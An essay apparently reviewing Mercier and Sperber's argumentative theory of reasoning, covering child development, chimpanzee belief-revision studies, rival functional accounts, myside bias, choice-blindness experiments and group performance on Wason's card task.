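If reasoning is an adaptation for argument, children should be able to judge arguments without much teaching. Children as young as three take some account of a speaker's competence, and between three and six they gradually learn to distrust people who mean them harm. Two critics of the 2011 article, John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky, pointed out that children can judge whom to trust long before they notice inconsistencies in an argument. Mercier and Sperber agreed, since they think judging the speaker is the main form of vigilance.

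Mercier and several colleagues have since tested whether young children prefer good reasons to circular ones. A circular reason only repeats the claim, as in "the dog went this way because it went this way". A better reason would be "because I saw it". The researchers found that preschoolers, including Japanese ones, can tell the two apart, and that even two-year-olds respond to the information in an argument.

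The philosopher Cathal O'Madagain raised a problem with these experiments, which Mercier and Sperber accept is real. A child who hears "because I saw it" may take it as just another piece of information, that the speaker was there, rather than as a reason for the claim. Mercier and Sperber reply that children of this age already produce arguments, and that in communication people usually learn to understand something before they can produce it. In 2019 they were still looking for a way to test the two explanations against each other.

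They also point out that outside the middle and upper classes of rich countries, adults talk to children much less, mostly tell them what to do, and feel no need to give reasons. Yet an experiment with young Maya children suggested that they, too, can tell some strong arguments from weak ones. This makes it unlikely that children need adults to teach them the skill, although they could pick it up from other children or by overhearing adults argue.

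There is hardly any archaeological evidence of what early humans argued about, so Mercier and Sperber rely on anthropologists' repeated observations of people arguing in small-scale traditional societies. They think argument is especially useful in fairly equal groups, where people often disagree. Most arguments anywhere are about small matters, such as who left the door open or whether somebody was lying.

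This is weak evidence about evolution. People in small-scale societies today are not early humans, and people everywhere may use an ability for something it didn't evolve to do. But the theory would be harder to defend if anthropologists had found many societies where people hardly argued. Experiments on group problem-solving in Japan and Guatemala provide a stricter test of whether argument works similarly across cultures.

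### Do chimpanzees weigh evidence?

Mercier and Sperber wrote in 2011 that there was no evidence of reasoning, as they define it, in other animals. They told Boyd in 2018 that they saw no precursor of it either, though they would be excited if somebody found one.

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, published in Science, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds about where food is when they get conflicting evidence. The chimpanzees kept to their first choice when the new evidence was weaker than the old, and switched when it was stronger. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes two such experiments with 15 chimpanzees. Each animal received a clue to one of two hiding places and chose, then received a clue to the other place and chose again. The animals were significantly more likely to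 switch if the first clue had been the weaker one.

An animal could do this just by following whichever clue made the stronger impression. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, accepts this in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, which describes a test meant to go further. The chimpanzees saw three boxes, one with strong evidence of food, one with weak evidence and one with none. When the researchers took away the box with strong evidence, the chimpanzees consistently picked the one with weak evidence, so they must have kept track of more than the best option. But they could have done this by having a degree of confidence in each box, without thinking about what their confidence was based on.

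The experiments in which the researchers undermined the first clue are harder to explain. In the version described in the 2026 abstract, 22 chimpanzees heard a rattle and chose the box it came from. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In another version, they saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it. In the comparison condition, the screen was transparent, so what they had seen could still be real food. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the experimenter had undermined the clue, whether they had heard it or seen it.

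Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees explicitly represent and weigh evidence, which comes close to reasoning as Mercier and Sperber define it. But a chimpanzee that sees the stone may just be inferring what is in the box from what made the noise, without thinking about its reasons for choosing the box. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, the psychologist Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees that the animals reflect in some way but says it is unclear how they could represent a belief without language. Mercier and Sperber argued in 2011 that any complex animal must be able to settle conflicts between, say, what it sees and what it remembers, and that this doesn't take reasoning.

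Evidence of logical inference in animals raises the same question. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) found that chimpanzees who had guessed which of two cups held food could correctly change their choice after learning what was in the other cup. They concluded that an animal doesn't need language to infer "not this one, so that one". Mercier and Sperber would call this inference, and would add that an animal can behave as if it were following a logical rule without representing the premises.

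If chimpanzees do think about their evidence, the theory needs some revision. Awareness of reasons would then be older than human argument and would first have helped animals reason alone. But the results do not show that argument is unimportant to human reasoning, since no chimpanzee in these experiments gave another a reason. Schleihauf suggests that the crucial addition in humans is social interaction, in which they "give and ask for reasons". The chimpanzees also gave up their first guess when they got better evidence, which helps an animal find food. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that the myside bias belongs to making a case and would be disastrous elsewhere in the mind.

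Comparisons between apes and children also suggest a social difference. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues let participants choose between two boxes that each held a reward. They then turned the boxes to show the rewards through lenses that made them look larger or smaller, according to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. When the new view conflicted with the first, apes and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. In a second experiment, a partner who had seen the rewards pointed to one of the boxes. When the partner disagreed with their choice, children of both ages tended to check again, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

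Chimpanzees may give more weight to another's choice when they can see that it rests on evidence. In the last experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a competitor chose the opposite box, and the chimpanzees could see whether the competitor had any evidence. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = .043), so the experiment needs repeating.

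Very young children do not always do better than animals on such tasks. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tested whether 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs would stop following an informant who proved unreliable. All three groups responded unselectively, though to different degrees. This makes it less certain that two-year-olds who respond to an argument understand how it supports its conclusion.

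### Is reasoning for thinking things through?

The main rival to the argumentative theory is still the classical view that reasoning serves the person who reasons. In *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran defend a version of this view that draws on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children first learn to talk to others and then turn the conversation inwards. On this account, reasoning has the form of a dialogue because it comes from dialogue, but its function is to help the thinker reach new conclusions.

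Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran argue that their view makes better sense of what happens in groups. If people reasoned only to persuade, discussion should make them better at defending their positions, but they often change their minds and find the truth. They also think Mercier and Sperber underestimate how useful conscious reasoning can be. In one experiment, people chose between a small heart-shaped chocolate and a larger one shaped like a cockroach. Most took the cockroach, apparently because the other choice was harder to justify. Mercier and Sperber consider this a mistake, given what psychologists know about disgust. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran reply that when our ancestors faced choices like this, those who reasoned would have got more food.

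Mercier and Sperber answer that their theory covers listeners as well as speakers, so they expect people in groups to change their minds. They also ask why reasoning would take the form of a dialogue if it were for solitary thought. Programmers who want a computer to reason do not normally write two characters who argue with each other. But this does not refute Vygotsky's followers, who can say that the dialogue form is left over from how people learned to reason. The myside bias is a better argument for Mercier and Sperber's theory. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran admit that someone who wants to know whether a hypothesis is true has no good reason to prefer looking for evidence that supports it.

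Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but thinks it later took on a new role in uniquely human abilities, a change of use that biologists call exaptation. Mercier and Sperber do not rule this out. They say only that the weaknesses of reasoning make more sense if argument is its main function. The remaining disagreement is about how much solitary reasoning has contributed to survival, which nobody has measured.

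Another proposal is that the capacity for argument evolved because it helps people predict the future more accurately. Its supporters distinguish this benefit from a person's immediate goal in arguing, which may be to win. The proposal can explain why arguments change minds, since a group that corrects its members' expectations will be better prepared. But Mercier and Sperber doubt that reasoning has any features designed for anticipating the future, and think that people rely more on imagination and mental simulation for that. Better predictions could also be one benefit of good arguments to listeners, in which case the proposal is compatible with the argumentative theory.

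### Is it for agreeing, or for showing off?

Andy Norman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes that reasoning evolved to align people's beliefs and intentions with one another as well as with the world (summarised in Stimmel, 2016, *Picking Sides*). People who hunted together needed a shared outlook, and giving reasons helped them to build and maintain one. Norman presents his proposal as an extension of the argumentative theory. It also gives a simple answer to Dogramaci, because if people need to act together, a speaker may benefit from agreement even when the agreed plan is not the best one.

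Mercier and Sperber accept that people use reasons to show which side they are on and to keep up a group's morale. But they reply that people can do the same with slogans, badges and plain statements of opinion, so these benefits don't explain why humans have a special ability to find and judge reasons. This reply works well against explanations based on loyalty and morale, but less well against one based on joint planning, where people who disagree may need to know why the others prefer a different plan.

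In *Reasoning as a lie detection device*, the cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles argues that people reason to advertise how good they are at detecting lies and errors, and that better knowledge for everyone is a side effect. Dessalles thinks natural selection is more likely to produce a selfish ability like this than one for improving shared knowledge. Mercier and Sperber reply that they also think reasoning serves the interests of individuals. They add that people who wanted to impress would look for the best possible argument, whereas most people use the first passable one that comes to mind. They compare reasoning to a crow's tail, which is drab but useful, rather than a peacock's.

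This comparison counts against the idea that people argue to seem brilliant. It doesn't fully rule out Dessalles's view, because people who want to show off a talent for finding errors should be demanding about other people's arguments, and according to Mercier and Sperber, they are. The two views might predict different behaviour in front of an audience. If Dessalles is right, people should be keener to point out an error when bystanders are watching, even if the error does not affect them.

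### Did culture build it?

In *The enduring enigma of reason*, Dutilh Novaes suggests looking at how social and cultural environments shape the way people produce and evaluate arguments. The best evidence for a cultural account is that the most impressive reasoning depends on long traditions, since nobody could invent modern mathematics alone. O'Madagain similarly argues that children learn which arguments are weak because a parent or teacher tells them. Sterelny's doubts about a reasoning module leave room for this kind of view, because people without a dedicated mechanism might build the skill from more general abilities.

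Mercier and Sperber grant that people need a lot of feedback to learn to produce good arguments. A child has to find out that "because I want it" will not persuade a brother to hand over his toy. But they think children already have much of the ability they need. A child who hears a new argument can use it for other conclusions but doesn't apply it to everything, so the child must have some sense of where it is relevant. At the end of their book, they say it is still unclear how far different cultural traditions have changed reasoning. The dispute is therefore about how much of the ability to reason evolved and how much comes from culture, and there are still too few findings from Maya children to settle it.

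The philosopher Dan Williams describes another way society might shape reasoning, which he calls a marketplace of rationalizations. People often want to hold a belief for reasons that have little to do with truth, such as loyalty to a group, but find it hard to do so without any justification. Commentators, politicians and others compete to supply justifications in return for money, attention or status. Unlike persuasion, this explains why people spend so much time on arguments for views they already hold.

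Mercier and Sperber can answer that readers collect such arguments to justify themselves or to use on other people. Williams's account also doesn't depend on a particular theory of why reasoning evolved, since a market could exploit an ability that evolved for something else. But the account does cast doubt on how demanding listeners are, because a person looking for a justification will not reject it for being one-sided and may be satisfied if friends find it plausible.

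### Individuals or groups?

Although argument can help a whole group find the right answer, Mercier and Sperber reject the idea that reasoning evolved through group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups whose members have it do better than other groups. If selection between groups had made humans cooperative, they say, members of a group would have much the same interests and could trust one another, so they would have no use for a resource-intensive ability to persuade doubters. People sometimes reason their way to better laws and techniques, but Mercier and Sperber think this is too rare to explain why the ability evolved.

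Boyd objected that group selection does not require members to lose all their selfish impulses. A group may need to cooperate only a little better than its competitors. The objection is fair, because people who only partly trust each other would still have plenty to argue about. Mercier and Sperber replied that they had no view on group selection in general and that their explanation does not depend on it. Dutilh Novaes also disputes their claim that reasoning must be an adaptation of individuals.

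*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show why it matters who benefits. In the model, two debaters each hold a set of beliefs and take turns making arguments. Each argument rules out some combinations of beliefs, and a debater whose combination is ruled out moves to the nearest one that remains. Debaters want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds, so each one's payoff is wv − d, where v is the number of true beliefs at the end, d is the number of changes along the way, and w is how much the debater values truth.

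For instance, if w is 3, a debater gains three points for each true belief and loses one for each change. A debater who makes four changes and ends with two true beliefs scores 2, while one who makes no changes and ends with one true belief scores 3. Debaters may therefore prefer cautious arguments, although the pair usually finds more truth if at least one argues boldly. Handfield and colleagues found many situations in which each debater's best strategy left both worse off. In some cases, making the debaters care more about truth led to worse results.

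This is a model of debate, not of evolution, and its debaters get no reward for persuading anyone. But it shows that a way of arguing can be good for a group without being good for the people who do it. Supporters of group selection would have to show that competition between groups was strong enough to overcome this. Mercier and Sperber avoid the problem by looking for benefits to each speaker and listener, so Dogramaci's question about speakers matters a great deal to their case.

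### How to tell the accounts apart

Almost every account can explain why people everywhere argue and why they start young. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need situations where the accounts predict different results. The table suggests one for each rival.

| Proposed function or origin | What would favour it over the argumentative theory |
|---|---|
| Individual deliberation | People who reason alone, and expect nobody to question them, look for objections to their own view as readily as for support. |
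| Prediction | Reasoning improves people's private forecasts more than imagination does, and the myside bias fades when a wrong forecast would be costly. |
| Aligning intentions | People who need to act together stop looking for better arguments once they agree, even if they know the plan may be wrong. |
| Advertising skill | People find more errors when others are watching, whether or not they have any interest in the conclusion. |
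| Making the social world fit one's beliefs | The bias is strong for beliefs about people, who might change, and weak for facts that nobody can influence. |
| Culture | People who grow up with little exposure to argument cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones. |

Some of these observations would damage the theory more than others. If reasoning also turned out to advertise skill or help with planning, Mercier and Sperber could add a secondary function and keep the rest of their theory. A finding that people reason without bias in private would be harder for them to accommodate, because they rely on the myside bias as evidence of what reasoning is for.

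## Do people judge their own arguments and other people's differently?

People who defend an opinion rarely mention objections to it, even when nobody is arguing with them. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologists David Perkins and Deanna Kuhn asked participants questions such as why children fail at school, or whether bringing back the military draft would give America more influence in the world. Participants thought for a few minutes, then defended their view to an experimenter. According to Mercier and Sperber, who review this work, most of the arguments were superficial, and participants generally failed to anticipate objections. They also offered plausible stories instead of evidence, but mostly because they had no evidence available. When later researchers supplied evidence, people preferred it to plausible stories.

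The participants could probably have found objections. In another experiment by Kuhn and her colleagues, nearly all the mock jurors who had reached a verdict could argue against a different one when the experimenters suggested it. In an experiment Shaw published in 1996, every participant quickly found counterarguments to someone else's claim. Mercier and Sperber conclude that people don't criticise their own views because they have no motive to, and that nobody in Perkins's and Kuhn's studies gave the participants one.

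One-sided thinking can also make people overconfident. In 1980, Asher Koriat and his colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Some participants then had to give reasons for their answer, some had to give reasons against it, and a control group gave none. Those who gave reasons against their answer were much less overconfident than the control group, while those who gave supporting reasons were about as overconfident. Mercier and Sperber infer that people think of supporting reasons without being asked. Supporting reasons may instead have no effect on confidence, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. But most people in the control group can't have thought hard about why they might be wrong, because then asking others to do so would have made little difference. Few of them can have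 cared about the Sabines, so people can think one-sidedly even when they have no strong opinion to defend.

### Wanting a claim to be false

If people can find objections but don't look for them, they should do better at logical problems when they dislike the claim they are testing. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), using versions of Wason's four-card problem. To solve it, people have to look for cases that would break a rule, and most don't. In one study, the rule implied that the participant would die early, and in another, it said that all members of some group had a certain trait. More than 50% of participants chose the right cards when the rule was an unflattering stereotype about their own group, compared with under 20% when the stereotype was flattering or about someone else.

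Subject matter can make the task easier, as with the rule about under-age drinkers, but it can't explain this result, because people outside the group did badly with the same unflattering rules. The participants seem to have been able to solve the task all along, and to have used that ability when they wanted to prove the rule wrong.

The effect may be more complicated with political claims. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* describes a similar task with claims about the 2012 American presidential election, such as that the incumbent always wins in a year when unemployment drops. People's reasoning depended jointly on their ideology, which candidate the claim favoured, and whether the election had already happened.

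Mercier and Sperber find the same pattern in other tasks. In the 2-4-6 problem, people are more likely to try to refute a hypothesis, and give it up more readily, if they think someone else proposed it. People are also better at judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises when the conclusion is absurd, such as "All fish are trout". They don't spend longer on these problems, but they seem to use the time to look for a way to prove the conclusion wrong.

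### Their own argument in a stranger's name

In most comparisons of how people judge their own arguments and other people's, the arguments differ, so people may reject more of others' arguments because those arguments are worse. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by getting people to judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs.

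The experiments used a technique called choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly change a participant's answer and see whether the participant notices. In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online, each with five possible answers, and wrote a reason for each answer. Then they saw each problem again, with a reminder of their answer and a different answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. They could then change their answer.

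On the fourth problem, the reminder was false. People who had answered correctly read that they had chosen the most common wrong answer, and people who had answered wrongly read that they had chosen the correct one. Their real answer and argument appeared as the other participant's. The second experiment, with 174 people, used the same trick. The table shows the choices of people who later said they hadn't noticed the trick, except for a few who switched to some other answer.

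| Experiment and original answer | Rejected own argument | Accepted own argument | Share rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, correct | 18 | 26 | 41% |
| First, wrong | 42 | 22 | 66% |
| Second, correct | 16 | 21 | 43% |
| Second, wrong | 34 | 15 | 69% |

In the first experiment, 60 of the 108 people (18 + 42) rejected their own argument, which is 56%. In the second, 50 of 86 (16 + 34) did, which is 58%. These are the figures people usually quote. With samples this small, neither is statistically distinguishable from 50%, which is how often people would reject their own argument if they chose between the two answers on the screen by tossing a coin.

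The difference in how often people rejected good and bad arguments is better evidence. Someone choosing at random would reject both equally often, but in each experiment people were about 25 percentage points more likely to reject their own argument if their answer had been wrong. As a result, the number of correct answers in the first experiment rose from 44 to 68 out of 108. Part of this improvement may have come from seeing the correct answer, since one of the two answers shown was always correct. People who had been wrong might have recognised it as better without finding a flaw in their own argument.

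The second experiment also shows how the same people treated their own arguments when they knew they had written them. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. On the problem that Trouche and colleagues later manipulated, only 19 of the 86 (22%) changed their answer, and people who had been right did so about as often as people who had been wrong (24% and 20%). Writing an argument hardly helped them tell whether they were right. This also means that their later improvement didn't come merely from seeing the problem again.

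However, the trick changed two things at once, because participants thought both that a stranger had written the argument and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people check any argument superficially if they already accept its conclusion, whoever wrote it. An experiment could test this by attributing people's own arguments to a stranger without changing their answers. If Trouche and colleagues are right, people should be almost as lenient with these arguments as with those they know are their own.

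### Who noticed the switch?

In the first experiment, 53% of participants said they had noticed the switch, and Trouche and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. In the second, 46% said they had noticed. The participants who noticed had done better on the logic problems. In the first experiment, 64% of those with the correct answer said they had noticed, against 41% of those with a wrong one. Neuroskeptic (2015), a pseudonymous blogger who wrote about the paper for Discover magazine, pointed out that a sceptic could conclude that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention.

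Inattention could explain an overall rejection rate near 50%, but not why people rejected more bad arguments than good ones. The remaining sample had more wrong answers, but this had little effect on the overall rate. About 53% of all participants had solved the manipulated problem. At the observed rejection rates for correct and wrong arguments, a group with that success rate would reject about 53% overall (0.53 × 41% + 0.47 × 66%), close to the reported 56%. On most of the other problems, where the arguments were not their own, the people who noticed the trick also rejected more arguments for wrong answers than for correct ones, though they might have behaved differently on the manipulated problem if the trick had fooled them.

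Many participants who said they had noticed the change probably hadn't. Only 32% of them could say which of the five problems the experimenters had altered, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Trouche and colleagues chose to exclude too many people rather than too few.

People may also notice such switches but keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs, then sometimes showed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants objected to 56% of the switches at the time and later identified 83% of the rest. Their pupils also widened when they saw the wrong photograph, even if they said nothing. Of the ten who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

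This casts more doubt on choice blindness in general than on the study of arguments. Trouche and colleagues described the trick to participants at the end and asked whether they had noticed it. When Grassi and colleagues did the same, every participant said yes. Half the participants in the second logic experiment heard beforehand that they would be paid whatever they answered, but this didn't change how many admitted noticing. Anyone who secretly recognised their own argument would probably have been more inclined to accept it, which would make the true rejection rate higher than the reported one.

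Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the logic experiments. An independent one is overdue, because the difference between good and bad arguments was only moderately significant in each experiment (p = .02). Some of the same researchers used choice blindness again, this time with opinions, in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. They note that people can recognise an opinion as their own from memory or from outside clues, as when academics look up their own articles to find out what they used to think. The false reminder in the logic experiments was such a clue.

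### Can people tell strong arguments from weak ones?

Listeners also have to recognise good arguments, or being critical would only make them stubborn. In an experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1979), students heard arguments for introducing a comprehensive final-year exam. Some heard strong arguments, including data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should have to take the exam because graduate students did. The strong arguments had much more influence than the weak ones on students who would have to sit the exam.

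Uleman, Kressel and Rim, in a commentary on the 2011 article, called this evidence completely circular, because Petty and Cacioppo had no principle for deciding which arguments were strong and had only tested in advance which ones people thought were strong. Mercier and Sperber reply that the pretest only confirmed a sensible judgement. One of the strong arguments was that graduates of schools with the exam earned higher starting salaries, and one of the weak ones was that leaving out the exam broke a tradition dating back to the ancient Greeks. The salaries plainly have more to do with whether the exam would benefit students. This is a fair answer for these examples, but it relies on readers sharing the researchers' intuition. Petty and Cacioppo also told some students that the exam would affect them and others that it would not, and a pretest doesn't explain why those with more at stake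 were more discriminating.

Judged by the independent standard of logic, people often look incompetent. Given "if there is a vowel, there is an even number" and "there is not an even number", about 40% of participants fail to conclude that there is no vowel. Mercier and Sperber reply that people handle the same form of argument well when someone uses it to persuade them.

Most everyday arguments are not logically valid, so researchers have also used probability theory to assess them. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have developed a Bayesian approach, in which an argument is stronger the more it should change how probable the listener thinks the conclusion is. By this standard, many traditional fallacies are good arguments in some circumstances.

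A slippery-slope argument can be a good one, even though such arguments are often called fallacies. For example, a town wants to allow a food stall in a park, and an opponent says that the stall will lead to a market that fills the whole park. If the stall would benefit residents by 10 units and the market would harm them by 100, the argument is a good reason to refuse when the chance that the stall leads to the market is above 10%, and a poor one when the chance is lower. According to Mercier and Sperber, people in experiments generally reject such arguments when they are weak and find them roughly as convincing as they should.

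Prior opinions still affect these judgements. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, mixed with 20 strong ones. One fallacy was that the world should not use more nuclear power because splitting atoms by force is unnatural. Participants knew they should judge only the justification. They gave the fallacies an average of 2.3 on a scale from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified), so they mostly recognised them as bad. But the more people favoured legal cannabis, for instance, the lower they rated bad arguments against it (a correlation of −.60).

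All 50 arguments were bad, so disagreement made people more accurate and agreement made them too lenient, as Trouche and colleagues would expect. These ratings therefore don't show by themselves that people are unfair to their opponents. Evidence of unfairness would be low ratings for *strong* arguments on the other side, and people do sometimes rate good studies as badly conducted when they dislike the results.

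### Does it matter who is arguing?

Mercier and Sperber predict that people may put more effort into understanding someone they respect, but that for a given amount of effort, the source should not affect their verdict on the argument. For example, a mathematical proof by a scoundrel should convince a competent audience as much as the same proof by a saint. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment in which the source didn't seem to affect people's verdicts.

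*Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (Trouche, Shao and Mercier, 2019) reports four experiments on arguments that prove their conclusions. According to the abstract, people's confidence in their own answer did not affect how they judged an argument against it. This supports the theory, but people's trust in the argument's source sometimes did affect their judgement.

With ordinary arguments, trust *should* matter, as when Sarah had only Martin's word that the subway line wasn't working. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the Bayesian approach can account for this, while traditional accounts of argument ignore the source. Dutilh Novaes goes further in *The role of trust in argumentation*, arguing that trust is fundamental to how people engage with arguments. Herne, Sipinen and colleagues ran a survey experiment on political arguments for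 *The Force of the Argument Source* and found that ratings of an argument depended on whether the person making it was partial.

A reader may discount a partisan's argument because they doubt its facts or suspect that the partisan has left something out. Both are reasonable. Distrust would count against the theory only if it made people reject a step in the reasoning that they could check for themselves. The exceptions in *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* therefore matter more than the political results.

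People may also hide what they think of an argument. Mercier and Sperber mention employees who agree with a foolish boss, and party members who publicly reject a criticism that privately bothers them. In an experiment by Yair Neuman and colleagues, participants avoided pointing out a fallacy in a polite conversation but had no trouble detecting it in a rougher one.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

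When people have no strong view, the search for reasons can determine what they choose. Psychologists call this reason-based choice. In Simonson's experiment, adding a third beer made the better of the first two easier to justify, but it gave people no reason to value quality over price, which was the choice they faced.

Simonson found that people expected less criticism for choosing the beer that the third one made look good, and gave more elaborate explanations for that choice. Their choices also matched their previously stated preferences less well. Other researchers found that the effect was weaker when people knew the products or had more detailed descriptions of them. Mercier and Sperber would expect this, because people have stronger intuitions in those cases.

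The same explanation may apply to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because they have already spent money or effort on it. Britain and France kept paying for Concorde after they knew it would never make a profit. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argue that people do this because they follow the principle "do not waste". Animals and young children don't seem to make the mistake, even though adults reason better. Adults make it less often when they can justify the waste.

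Giving reasons sometimes makes choices worse. In experiments that Mercier and Sperber review, people who had to explain their preferences chose things that they later liked less, and people who had to give reasons became worse at predicting basketball results. A 2008 meta-analysis by Acker found no overall advantage for unconscious thought, so these findings don't justify the popular conclusion that it is better to distract oneself and let the unconscious decide. But conscious thought had no significant advantage over choosing immediately either, although on the classical view it should help when someone has a list of pros and cons and a few minutes to consider them.

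Reasoning can also lead people to judge their own behaviour more leniently than other people's. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno let participants assign themselves either a short, fun task or a long, hard one, knowing that somebody else would get the other. Participants who took the easy task rated their decision as fairer than people left with the hard one did. The difference disappeared when participants had to make this judgement while doing another mental task. Apparently, they did not intuitively judge themselves more leniently than others, and needed time to think of excuses.

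All of this is compatible with a simpler explanation based on memory. In *Query theory*, Weber and Johnson propose that people making a choice search their memory for evidence about one option at a time, and that finding evidence for the first option temporarily makes evidence for the others harder to recall. This favors whichever option they consider first. In countries where people are organ donors by default, for example, they may think of reasons to donate before they think of reasons not to. Weber and Johnson add that this effect occurs only when people come up with reasons themselves, not when they hear them from others, so their theory could also explain why people are more one-sided as speakers than as listeners.

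Mercier and Sperber welcome the memory account and say it does not compete with their theory, because it describes how people find reasons, not why they evolved to find them that way. This is true, but the account still makes one-sidedness weaker evidence of what reasoning is for, because if memory works like this for everything, one-sided arguments could be a by-product. The account does not explain Dawson's card task as well, since people there looked for evidence *against* the rule they had just read.

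### Are some people less biased?

If limited mental resources cause an error, people with greater resources should make it less often. Most reasoning errors follow this pattern, but myside bias hardly does. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed studies that measured the bias in many different ways and concluded that its size has very little to do with intelligence. In one of these studies, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and those with higher cognitive ability favored their own side just as much.

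Scores on a questionnaire about open-mindedness do not predict who avoids myside bias, although avoiding it is close to what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), who describe 25 years of work on the questionnaire in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, call this disconcerting. The questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Scores on it were related to all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking, and for 17 of them the relation remained after the researchers took cognitive ability into account. Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin found that liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores, but later work did not replicate this.

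Recent studies give mixed evidence on whether open-minded or analytic thinkers judge arguments more fairly. Among the Finns, people with higher scores for open-minded thinking or scientific reasoning gave the fallacies lower ratings (correlations of −.38 and −.39). But open-minded people were harsher only about bad arguments against genetically modified food (−.38), not for it (.04), as one would expect if they simply tended to favour such food. Marin and colleagues also review earlier studies with conflicting results. In some, analytic thinkers could recognise a strong counterargument whatever their own opinion, while in others they were more skilled at interpreting information to suit themselves.

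In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, Ban, Mahmud and Osman (2026) had 57 college students in China wear eye-tracking glasses while reading one passage for genetically modified food and one against it. The students looked longer at the passage they agreed with and returned to it more often. Afterwards, they listed more arguments for their own side. Both tendencies were weaker in students who knew more about the subject or had more sophisticated beliefs about how scientists justify their claims. However, the sample was small, and the passage in favour was always on the left. If most of the students leaned the same way, the page layout could have caused some of the apparent bias in reading.

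Stanovich and Toplak think the explanation may lie in the difference between ordinary beliefs and convictions. They imagine a visitor to a planet just like Earth, except that roses there are always brown. The visitor would accept this, but would start to argue if told that left-handed people there were morally inferior. Convictions involve people's values and their sense of who they are, and someone who can set aside an ordinary belief may be unable to set aside a conviction. Questionnaires don't capture this difference because they ask about "opinions" in general. People who agree that opinions should change with the evidence may be thinking of their preference for Pepsi rather than how they voted.

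Some topics reliably produce more bias than others, but people who are very biased on one topic are not especially biased on others. This makes the missing correlations less surprising. Suppose people's bias scores on any two topics correlate at only 0.1. Then even a perfect measure of a person's general tendency to be biased would correlate with their score on a single topic at most at about 0.32, the square root of 0.1, and a questionnaire would correlate with it less strongly.

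Mercier and Sperber think people prepare arguments mainly for opinions that others are likely to challenge, which can explain why topics differ. But people may also defend convictions because giving them up would hurt, even when no one is likely to challenge them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study convictions that people never expect to discuss.

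## Do people reason better when they argue in groups?

In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave Wason's card task, with an abstract rule, to 143 American college students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups chose correctly. Seven of the ten groups that discussed the problem straight away solved it, as did eight of the ten whose members first answered alone. Mercier and Sperber quote the higher figure, 80%, in their 2011 article.

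In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve the card task and then estimate how well individuals and groups would do. Most underestimated how much discussion helps, and so did specialists.

### How well should a group do?

Psychologists often compare groups with a benchmark called "truth wins", in which one member who has the right answer convinces the rest. If 10% of people can solve a problem alone, the chance that nobody in a group of five can solve it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A group of five should therefore succeed 41% of the time, and a group of six 47% of the time. If groups could succeed only this way, the chance that 15 or more out of 20 groups of six would succeed is about 1%.

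Part of the gap may arise because the estimate for individuals is too low. The 9% in Moshman and Geil's study came from three students out of 32, so the true rate in that population could easily have been twice as high. At 20%, the benchmark rises to 67% for groups of five and 74% for groups of six, which is about what they found. But most studies of the abstract task put the rate for individuals nearer 10%, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

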